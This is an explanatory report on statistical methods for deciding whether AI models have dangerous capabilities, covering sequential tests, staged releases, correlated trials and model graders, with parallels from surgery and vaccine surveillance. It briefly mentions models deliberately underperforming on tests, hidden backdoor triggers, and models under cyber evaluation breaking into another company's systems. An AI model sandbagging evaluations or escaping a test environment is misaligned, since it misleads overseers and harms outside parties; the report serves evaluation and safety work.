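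Returning to 1 in 860 takes 35 clean trials on the new checkpoint, compared with 54 for a first clearance. The saving depends on the assumed 2% chance, which nobody knows how to estimate. A developer who assumed 0.1% would need only 8 clean trials. An evaluator who doesn't trust such estimates should run the full test again.

Xie (2026) similarly argues, in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, that when a detector signals a change in a system already in use, the old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions. According to Frontier Model Forum, results can also expire when the model stays the same, because elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, keeps improving after release. An ability that nobody could reach at launch may become reachable months later. The Forum's report suggests leaving a margin for such improvements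 or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

### When developers test during training

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-level system in which developers track easy-to-run "leading indicators" during training, such as scores on automated benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They run more resource-intensive evaluations when these indicators, or the plans for the model, suggest a significant jump in ability.

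Before training begins, developers consider the planned amount of computation, any new architectures or algorithms, and whether the model will be a major launch. During training, a clear departure from the pattern of earlier model generations can prompt an immediate investigation. An unexpectedly low score can too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Many developers also decide in advance to carry out a fuller assessment after a set increase in performance or a set period of time, even if the model seems far from dangerous.

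Comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days. A closer assessment of specific abilities takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, and developers usually do it near the end of development, so fully evaluating every checkpoint is impractical. Some developers are exploring a shortcut: evaluating a nearby checkpoint thoroughly, then using automated metrics to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. According to the report, these techniques "are not yet reliable", so developers make conservative estimates of how abilities might change between thorough evaluations.

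The report states no false-alarm rate, no miss rate and no rule for combining results across checkpoints. It advises developers to select too many models for further testing rather than too few, for the same reason that the running example sets beta below alpha. It gives mixed support to fixing the analysis in advance, which any sequential test requires. Some developers write down their protocols and statistical plans beforehand, but the report considers this sometimes undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. The examples it cites date from early 2025, so practice may have changed.

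The two levels fit the statistical designs fairly well. A developer could run CUSUM on an indicator that is easy to measure and, when it raises an alarm, run a full Wald test on the current checkpoint. Xie recommends roughly this approach for deployed systems, which involves choosing a score linked to safety or performance, estimating how it normally behaves, and applying a rule that detects lasting departures from that behavior.

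During training, though, there may be no normal behavior to estimate. Benchmark scores and perplexity improve steadily, so a CUSUM designed for a constant level would soon raise a false alarm over ordinary progress. The developer would have to monitor the difference between the score and a forecast instead, and the false-alarm rate would then depend on how accurate the forecast was. The method suits later fine-tuning better, because the intended changes are narrower.

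### Comparing a new version with an old one

An evaluator may not know what success rate to call safe, but may have an earlier version of the model that people already trust. The evaluator can then test whether the new version behaves differently. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for this that requires only the ability to send prompts to both models.

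The evaluator sends each prompt to both models and scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the scores from earlier batches, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. Its predictions serve as bets. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each prompt:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

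where $b_t$ is the old model's score, $b'_t$ is the new model's, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change that the evaluator is willing to tolerate. If the two models differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most one if the hypothesis is true. It follows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks. The evaluator declares a change when it does.

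Richter and colleagues first tested whether the method could detect damage by fine-tuning three openly available models to remove their safety training. They saved ten checkpoints of each model and compared every checkpoint with its original 48 times. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

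They then set a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks made it more toxic each time. With $\varepsilon$ equal to the difference produced by changing the sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run. As $\varepsilon$ approached the true size of a change, the test flagged it less often, as it should. For one version, the test raised three false alarms in 24 runs at two values of $\varepsilon$. At a true rate of 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem.

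Tuning on a mixture of tasks that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes increased toxicity the most, even more than in a version deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a good argument for testing after every update, including updates that have nothing to do with safety.

The test has limits that matter for dangerous abilities. It needs a reliable way to score the behavior, and it isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts don't set off. The experiments measured toxicity and translation, where most answers carry some information. If two models succeed at a task 2% and 10% of the time, a fixed-sample comparison with the error rates of the running example needs roughly 270 trials of each model, or 540 in all, by the usual normal approximation, compared with 127 when the evaluator already knows the safe rate.

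An evaluator who compares each version only with the one just before it can miss a gradual rise in the success rate. Suppose the evaluator tolerates a rise of one percentage point per comparison. A model that gains one point per version then goes from 2% to 10% in eight updates without ever exceeding the tolerance. The same can happen with the relative assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which a developer judges a new model by its similarity to one already considered safe. To prevent this, the evaluator should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full evaluation.

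## Can the stages of a deployment form one test?

Developers often release a model in steps, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to the public. Wald's test fits these steps well. The observations are now real attempts at the dangerous task, each checked and scored. If the likelihood ratio reaches the upper boundary, the developer withdraws the model or restricts it. If the ratio falls to the lower boundary, the developer widens access. While the ratio is between the boundaries, the developer stays at the present stage and keeps watching.

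A single likelihood ratio should not run through all the stages, though, any more than through all the checkpoints of a training run. Each widening of access should start a new test, because the users change even if the model does not. Customers bring tools, skills and motives that staff lack, and the success rate depends on the users as well as the model. In a single test, the developer's staff could produce the 54 straight failures needed for a safety verdict before any customer has used the model.

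Each test has an actual false-alarm rate of 2.9%, so a safe model triggers at least one false alarm over three stages about 8% of the time. A model that is dangerous from the start must pass two tests to reach the public, and it does so about once in 10,000 times if the two verdicts are independent. If the danger appears only when customers attach their own tools, the staff test offers no protection, and the model reaches the public about once in 100 times.

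At the public stage, the developer cannot widen access further, so concluding that the system is safe can only justify lighter monitoring. A developer who wants to keep monitoring at that stage would switch to a CUSUM.

### While the test is undecided

*More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) tells an undecided evaluator to "collect another observation". When inspectors tested munitions, this used some ammunition and time, but the rest of the batch could wait in a warehouse. A deployed model stays in use while the evaluator collects more observations.

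Collecting evidence in deployment can do harm, because a successful break-in there is real, unlike one on a mock server, which hurts nobody. In the running example, the test takes 42 trials on average to reach a verdict on a dangerous model, so the model succeeds about 4.2 times before the test ends. Even a safe model succeeds about 1.7 times before the developer clears it.

Testing inside the company can cause harm too. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident added urgency to the company's work on safeguards at every stage of training.

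Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that the final sample size matters a lot in a clinical trial because recruiting patients is expensive, while a slight delay in finding a side effect harms only the few people in the trial. Once a vaccine is on the market, another year of surveillance costs little, but every week of delay exposes people outside the surveillance system. The chance of raising an alarm then matters most, followed by the time it takes to raise one, and the final sample size matters least. For a widely released AI model, the expected sample size that matters is likewise the one under the danger hypothesis.

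### When observations cost more if the model is dangerous

The earlier cost formula charged the same amount, $c$, for every trial. Suppose instead that checking an attempt costs $c$ and that each success does additional harm $h$. The average cost of an observation is then $c_s = c + 0.02h$ for a safe model and $c_d = c + 0.10h$ for a dangerous one. By the argument behind Wald's equation, the average cost of all the observations is this amount times the expected sample size, so the average total cost is

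$$\pi_s\,[\,w_\alpha\,\alpha + c_s\,E_s(N)\,] + \pi_d\,[\,w_\beta\,\beta + c_d\,E_d(N)\,].$$

Any testing rule has the same expected cost of mistakes as the SPRT with the same two error rates (matching them exactly may require a random choice when the ratio lands on a boundary). By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, the SPRT's expected sample size is no larger under either hypothesis, so its total cost is no higher for any positive $c_s$ and $c_d$. This argument would fail if the SPRT minimized only one of the two expected sample sizes, or only their sum, because another rule could then have a lower total cost by using fewer samples on dangerous models and more on safe ones.

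The best boundaries do move. With starting odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous, the best boundaries are 19.8 and 0.0105 if all observations are equally bad, a false alarm is as bad as about 170 of them, and a miss is as bad as about 17,000. Suppose an observation on a dangerous model is instead five times as bad, which is the ratio when harm far outweighs the cost of checking. Ignoring overshoot, the best upper boundary then falls to about 7.1, while the lower one only rises to 0.0107. The lower boundary barely moves because a model near it is almost certainly safe, so the extra harm from a dangerous one hardly counts.

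With the new boundary, two successes are enough to conclude that the system is dangerous if the second comes by trial 16, instead of trial 4. The false-alarm rate rises from 2.9% to about 8%. That is a fairly small change for a fivefold difference in cost, and all of the theory still holds when the developer uses the new boundary.

### Harm that is permanent or grows

The argument above assumes that harm adds up in equal steps and that a verdict of danger still has some value when it comes, but some harms meet neither condition.

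Suppose a single success does all the damage, as when someone uses the model to release a pathogen. The evaluator needs at least two successes to declare danger, so the verdict always comes too late. Lowering the boundary to 5 would allow an alarm after one success, which is still too late. In the cost formula, $w_\beta$ was the loss from a wrong verdict, but here the loss happens before any verdict, so a correct verdict can't prevent it. The evaluator has to collect evidence from harmless events instead, such as mock tasks or attempts that a safeguard has blocked.

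A developer may also be unable to act on the verdict. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't take back the copies, so it can't withdraw the model if the evidence later crosses the upper boundary.

Harm that grows with each stage causes a different problem. Wald's test minimizes the average number of trials, which is the right aim only if total harm is proportional to that number. Suppose the developer keeps widening access during the test, so that the harm per observation doubles every 20 trials. After trial 127, about 60% of undecided runs are still undecided 20 trials later. Each block of 20 trials then adds $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ times as much expected harm as the one before, so the expected total is infinite. The fixed test of 127 trials has finite expected harm, so it is better than Wald's test in this case.

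The proof of optimality assumes that the evaluator faces the same problem after every trial, apart from an updated probability of danger. This fails if exposure grows, because the problem then also depends on the stage, and the best limits on that probability change from stage to stage. An evaluator could compute the limits by working backwards from the last stage, as with a capped test. Holding access constant until the test ends is simpler, and it keeps the harm per observation roughly constant. This is the main reason to read the continuation region as "stay at the present stage" instead of "carry on with the release plan".

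### Acting before a verdict

A developer does not have to hold access constant while the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has at least twice acted as though a system had been found dangerous. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can operate a computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

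On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this judgment on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Astra had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, as Tarre reports in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). After gathering more evidence, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools, can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction.

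In Wald's terms, the evidence on 7 August lay in the continuation region, and 25 days later OpenAI announced a danger verdict. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already slowing the release when it made the August statement.

A "cannot rule out" standard starts from a presumption of danger, much as the test by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi does, and this changes a developer's incentives. A developer who presumes safety can avoid bad news by running few trials, but one who presumes danger and runs few trials can rule out very little and has to keep the safeguards on. The drawback is that a harmless model stays restricted until someone pays for enough testing to clear it.

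Two days after the danger verdict, OpenAI released Astra broadly with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The verdict was about the model's ability, but the public received the model with safeguards around it. Whether that combination is safe is a separate hypothesis with its own success rate, and it needs its own test. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also raise false alarms by mistaking legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. When that happens, a ChatGPT user may have to review the flagged action, and a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

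### Surgeons and a murderous doctor

For over twenty years, medical researchers have applied tests like Wald's to events that harm people. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied one retrospectively to three sets of records: deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them; deaths after heart surgery on infants in Bristol; and the results of a team of heart surgeons in London.

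The test has to allow for the fact that some patients are much more likely to die than others. The paper *Debate*, on how best to monitor surgical performance, sets out the usual scores. If patient $t$ would normally die with probability $p_t$, and the danger hypothesis is that the odds of death are $R$ times as high, the running sum changes by

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t}\ \text{ if the patient dies}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t}\ \text{ if the patient survives}.$$

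In a test for doubled odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the sum, and the death of one with a 30% risk adds 0.43. Survival subtracts 0.02 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. An AI evaluator could score tasks of different difficulty this way, taking $p_t$ from an older model that people trust.

The Bristol test could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register. The London surgeons showed no significant deviation. The alarm for Shipman could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. Police arrested him in 1998.

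Even the earlier alarm would have come late. According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), Shipman killed the 65th of his 215 confirmed victims in January 1986, just after that alarm would have sounded. The alarm was also only theoretical, because nobody was collecting the death rates of individual doctors.

A later study applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve set off the alarm, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. At the same rate, the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would set off about 320 alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore call the method a "screening tool" that should lead to a careful investigation, not directly to an accusation.

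A study of hospitals gave a cleaner result. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted Wald test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, covering 83 hospital-years. The test used doubled odds as the danger hypothesis, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. It flagged six events at three hospitals, compared with five at two hospitals in the state's public reports.

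### Vaccines

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the medical records of several large health plans, initially tried Wald's original test. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the test gave opposite verdicts on the same vaccine when researchers set the danger hypothesis at a 20% increase in risk and when they set it at a doubling. The same problem arises when an AI model falls between the two hypotheses. When events are rare, a test for doubled risk drifts towards a verdict of safety whenever the true risk is below about 1.44 times normal, so a vaccine that raises the risk by 20% would usually pass.

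Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, devised the maximized SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which he and his colleagues published in full in 2011. The danger hypothesis is any increase in risk, and the test uses the increase that best fits the data. With $c$ cases observed and $\mu$ expected at normal risk, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LLR} = (\mu - c) + c\,\ln(c/\mu)$$

when $c$ is greater than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. The test signals when this exceeds a critical value, which the researchers compute beforehand so that the false-alarm rate is 5% over the whole surveillance. If the test reaches a preset limit without a signal, surveillance ends.

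Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, ran it weekly on a new meningitis vaccine. After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, none of the outcomes had signalled:

| Outcome within 42 days | Cases observed | Cases expected | LLR | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a usually temporary paralysis) | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 2.86 |
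| Facial paralysis | 7 | 7.50 | 0 | 3.42 |
| Low platelet count | 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 2.86 |

The first row is weak evidence of safety. If the vaccine had raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome tenfold, the researchers would have expected 1.8 cases, with about a 17% chance of seeing none. Davis reports that the early lack of a signal still reassured federal agencies, and vaccination continued while they waited for larger studies. Like OpenAI, they acted before a verdict, but in the opposite direction. Stopping a useful vaccine would also have caused deaths, so the cautious choice was less obvious.

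Lieu and colleagues also applied the test to old records of a rotavirus vaccine that caused a bowel obstruction. The test would have signalled after 16 weeks, about when doctors' voluntary reports first revealed the problem. The system did better with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. It detected more seizures than expected, and further analysis put the risk at about twice that of two separate injections. Officials then advised separate injections for the first dose but did not withdraw the combined vaccine.

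Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring several cases before a test can signal sometimes makes it faster, because the critical value can be lower. With a surveillance limit of 20 expected cases and a true doubling of risk, requiring six cases cut the average time to a signal from 6.96 to 6.57 expected cases and raised the chance of a signal from 92% to 95%. For a tenfold risk, however, it more than doubled the average time, from 0.28 to 0.60 expected cases. An AI developer who fears a sudden large danger should probably not wait for six incidents.

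### Baselines, missing reports and new users

These tests worked because the researchers could count the events and knew roughly how many to expect. Deaths are hard to miss, and death certificates record them. For their vaccine test, Lieu and colleagues chose only well-defined outcomes. They left out complaints like dizziness because vague outcomes had caused false signals in pilot work. They took the normal rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, 1.4 cases per 100,000 people per year, from earlier records.

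AI developers know how many people use a model, but not how many break-ins happen without it. They can at least measure the model's own behavior before release. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same task many times to estimate how often each response occurs, then use that distribution as the reference for later monitoring. They acknowledge that the sample may miss rare responses, and those matter most here.

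Incidents are also harder to count than deaths. Attackers don't report their successes, and a victim may not know that an AI system was involved. Unreported successes distort the test just as successes missed by a grader do. If the developer learns of only one success in five, a 10% model looks like a safe one and passes 97% of the time.

A developer who knew that only one success in five is recorded could test 0.4% against 2% instead. A safety verdict would then take at least 282 clean trials instead of 54. But the share isn't constant. If news coverage prompted victims to report everything, a safe model's recorded rate would rise from 0.4% to 2%, and the test would classify it as dangerous. The vaccine researchers had a similar problem. Davis describes how better data collection made an older whooping cough vaccine look safer than its replacement until they corrected for the trend.

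Correcting for repeated looks doesn't remove errors like these, so *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines MaxSPRT with a separate correction for systematic error. Late information is also a problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, most sequential methods assume that data from earlier looks never change. If a company discovers a break-in months later, a case recorded as a failure has to be changed to a success, possibly after the developer has already widened access.

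A changing set of users is easier to handle if the developer keeps a comparison group. The vaccine researchers compared vaccinated people with others of a similar age who had visited a doctor at about the same time, so a general rise in an illness affected both groups. A developer could keep some customers on the older version during a release and compare incidents. With equal groups and the critical value of 2.89 that Lieu and colleagues used for facial paralysis, five incidents with the new version and none with the old would give a signal, but four and none would not. The comparison is fair only if the developer assigns the versions, because customers who choose the newest model may also try the hardest tasks.

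## Where are the observations not independent, and what does that do to the error rates?

Wald's test needs trials that are independent given each hypothesis, which is the condition Good stated. Whether the model's true success rate is 2% or 10%, the result of one trial must not change the chance of success on the next. It's easy to confuse this with unconditional independence, a stronger claim that no one should expect to hold.

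Suppose an evaluator starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous, which gives the first trial a 2.8% chance of success. If it succeeds, danger becomes more likely, and the second trial's chance of success rises to 4.9%. The trials are correlated only because both depend on which hypothesis is true, and without that dependence the first trial would not be evidence about danger. Schlosshauer and Wheeler, writing on how pieces of evidence cohere, use the fact that when two pieces are independent given a yes-or-no hypothesis, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the hypothesis. Each trial has a correlation of about 0.15 with the hypothesis, so two trials have a correlation of about 0.02 with each other.

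To check the test's independence assumption, an evaluator has to look at repeated results from a single model. Correlation in results pooled from many models does not by itself show a fault in the test.

Whether observations are independent also depends on what the hypothesis is about. A 2% success rate on a pool of tasks could mean that the model solves every task 2% of the time, or that it solves one task in fifty every time and the rest never. Five runs of one task count as five trials in the first case but only one in the second. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh context, may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but warns that treating them like answers from different people inflates the sample size.

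### Five identical runs of each task

In the extreme case, an evaluator runs each task five times, all five runs agree, and the evaluator counts them as five independent trials. A solved task then adds 8.05 to the sum of log-likelihood ratios. This is more than the width of the continuation region, 7.54, so one solved task crosses the upper boundary from anywhere inside the region. A failed task subtracts 0.43, so 11 failed tasks bring the sum to −4.68, past the lower boundary at −4.55.

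The verdict now depends only on whether the model solves any of its first 11 tasks. A safe model solves at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{11} = 19.9\%,$$

and a dangerous model solves none with probability

$$0.90^{11} = 31.4\%.$$

The target error rates were 5% and 1%. After 11 failed tasks, the evaluator's likelihood ratio is about 0.009, but the correct ratio is 0.39, which barely favors safety.

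The evaluator would see no sign of the problem in the results. The test would even look efficient, because it takes fewer than 50 runs on average for a safe model, compared with 85 when the trials are independent. A fixed test is affected too, though less. With 25 tasks run five times each and danger declared at six successes, its false-alarm rate is about 9% and its miss rate about 27%. Wald's test does worse partly because it stops sooner and so covers fewer tasks.

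The number of repeats changes the two error rates differently, as exact calculation shows:

| Identical runs per task | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.97% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 53% |
| 54 or more | 2% | 90% |

As the number of repeats per task grows, misses keep rising, while false alarms rise and then fall. False alarms fall because the verdict comes to depend on so few tasks that a safe model rarely gets the chance to solve one. With 54 repeats, failing a single task is enough to clear the model. Counting each task once would restore the planned error rates, but clearing a model that solves nothing would then take 54 different tasks, or 270 runs at five runs per task.

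Developers do sample several responses to the same prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, which came from 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses each. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The share of responses that were bad can't be calculated from the report, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. On one of the four prompts, about half were.

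### Partial dependence and the design effect

Real runs rarely agree perfectly. Survey statisticians summarize partial agreement with a number called the design effect. If trials come in groups of $m$, and any two trials in a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average result is larger than it would be for independent trials by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho.$$

Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the effective sample size. Five identical runs have $\rho = 1$ and a factor of 5, so they count as one trial. Even small correlations matter when groups are large. Kaur gives the example of a benchmark with 25 prompts written from each template and a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

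Dividing every step of the running sum by the design effect corrects Wald's test when the runs are identical, but not in general. The test requires the probability of each particular result, whereas the design effect describes only the variance of an average.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, so that the design effect for five runs is 3. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard way to model this correlation. It gives each task its own success rate, drawn at random around the model's overall rate. The table shows the likelihood ratio from one task, calculated in three ways.

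| Successes in five runs | Runs counted as independent | Sum divided by the design effect | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 14.6 | 5.9 |

Dividing by the design effect greatly overstates the evidence of danger from a task solved five times and greatly understates it from a task solved once. Under the beta-binomial model, most of the evidence lies in whether the AI system solved the task at all. Kaur also calls this adjustment a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial. The beta-binomial's weakness here is that it needs a value for the correlation, which may differ between safe and dangerous systems.

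The design effect increases with group size, and if all the trials in a sequential test belong to one group, that group keeps growing until the test stops. The effective sample size can then never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand trials are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones, yet the test will clear a model after 54 failures.

Mingoti (2003), in *A note on the sample size required in sequential tests*, studied Wald's test for the share of defective items when inspection results are correlated. The required sample grows with the correlation, and it is much larger when defects are rare, as dangerous capabilities usually are.

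### How strong the dependence is in practice

The usual starting point for language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the ordinary standard error of a benchmark score with one that accounts for related questions. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary across new sets of questions. The last column converts the difference into an effective number of questions.

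| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | How the questions in a group are related | Widening of the standard error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | Same passage of text | 3.05 times | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | Same passage of text | 1.10 times | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | Same question in different languages | 1.88 times | About 710 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H between three and four, which explains part of the gap. The correlation within a group also works out much higher in DROP, at roughly 0.5 compared with 0.1. The widening therefore has to be measured for each benchmark. It would also have to be measured for a set of mock servers built from a few templates, where a model that can break into one server can probably break into others built from the same template.

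Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*). On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so five runs give about as much information as 1.3 independent runs.

If the running example had this correlation, and the evaluator counted all five runs of each task as independent, a dangerous model would fail every run of its first 11 tasks about 16% of the time under the beta-binomial model, so the miss rate would be at least that high. This is only an illustration, because the correlation was measured on ordinary programming problems and may differ when successes are rare. The experiment also used a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers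 are, and a higher one would probably lower the correlation.

Zhou and colleagues also show that the correct width of the interval depends on the hypothesis. The interval from pooling all the runs was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone. For the median model, repeating each problem without limit would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by only 14%. They therefore recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to measure the correlation, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

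Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues for running each prompt more times. Broadwater ran four models three times on each of about 225 harmful or risky prompts at temperature zero, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With up to 100 runs per prompt, some prompts that had looked safe occasionally failed, and the estimated failure rate for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

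Broadwater treats each run as an independent trial. That is reasonable for a claim about one prompt, but the paper's figures show that it does not hold across the whole set of prompts. In the trials with three runs per prompt, one model failed about 32% of its runs. If those runs had been independent across the set, the model would have had no failures on about 32% of the prompts. It had none on roughly two-thirds, close to the 68% expected if all three runs of a prompt always gave the same result. Differences between models can't explain this gap, because the comparison uses only one model.

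The two recommendations serve different purposes. Running one prompt many times shows whether a model that usually refuses will sometimes comply, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. Running many different prompts shows how often the model succeeds across the pool, which is what the running example tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for calculating errors of this kind, reports that researchers still largely publish evaluation scores without error bars.

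### Graders that make the same mistakes

A grader can also make trials depend on one another. Random slips only change the measured success rate. But a grader that misreads one kind of break-in will tend to misread it every time, so all the trials of that kind go wrong together. (A mistake that affects every trial is a worse problem, because no number of trials reveals it.)

Evaluators who use a language model as the grader often ask it several times, or ask several models, and count the votes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from each of seven models and compared them with human labels. On the balanced part of their data, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 settings, a statistical model that assumed independent ratings gave a 95% interval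 for the rate of wrongly accepted answers that excluded the value implied by the human labels.

Using different models as judges helps, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

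Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that more accurate graders can be less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, measured a higher correlation between graders from the same model family (0.53) than between graders from different families (0.34).

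| Graders | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ten ratings (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

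Hossain and colleagues also measured how this affects a significance test. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether the graders significantly preferred one group of answers. In one category, a test that counted each vote as an observation found a significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once. The gap varied widely by subject, and in mathematics it was at most two percentage points.

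### Checkpoints that share weights and tests

Neighboring checkpoints share most of what they have learned, and developers often give them the same tasks, so their trials are not independent. The earlier CUSUM figures for a series of checkpoints are based on independent trials and change a lot without that assumption.

Suppose the evaluator uses the same 20 tasks at every checkpoint, and a model either always solves a task or never does. If the model solves two of the 20, the CUSUM rises by about 1.7 per checkpoint and reaches the threshold of log 1,000 by the fifth. If it solves only one, the 19 failures cancel the success each time and the alarm never sounds. About 6% of safe models solve two or more, so the false-alarm rate over ten checkpoints is about 6% instead of 3%. More seriously, about 39% of dangerous models solve at most one of the 20 tasks, so the evaluator will never detect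 them, whereas with fresh tasks detection takes about four checkpoints on average.

Real checkpoints differ more than this. Hossain and colleagues made the nearest measurement, but of grading errors rather than success at tasks. Two graders trained from the same base model, differing only in random seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Successive checkpoints of one training run are probably more alike than those two graders.

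### Testers who learn from the last result

A skilled tester chooses tasks based on earlier results rather than at random, trying a variation after a near miss and trying to repeat a success. The chance of success on the next attempt then depends on those results, even if the model's abilities are fixed.

For this reason Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again with no shared notes. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, as Kaur supposes, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Counting a hundred failed prompts as independent trials, at the rates of the running example, would give a ratio of about 1/5,000. By Kaur's count, it takes three failed campaigns to cross Wald's lower boundary.

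The 90% and 10% are invented, and real values are hard to estimate. An evaluator would have to run campaigns against a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often they find it, and against models known to be safe to estimate the second figure. Kaur reports that developers routinely build models known to have a dangerous ability but almost never publish how often their campaigns find it.

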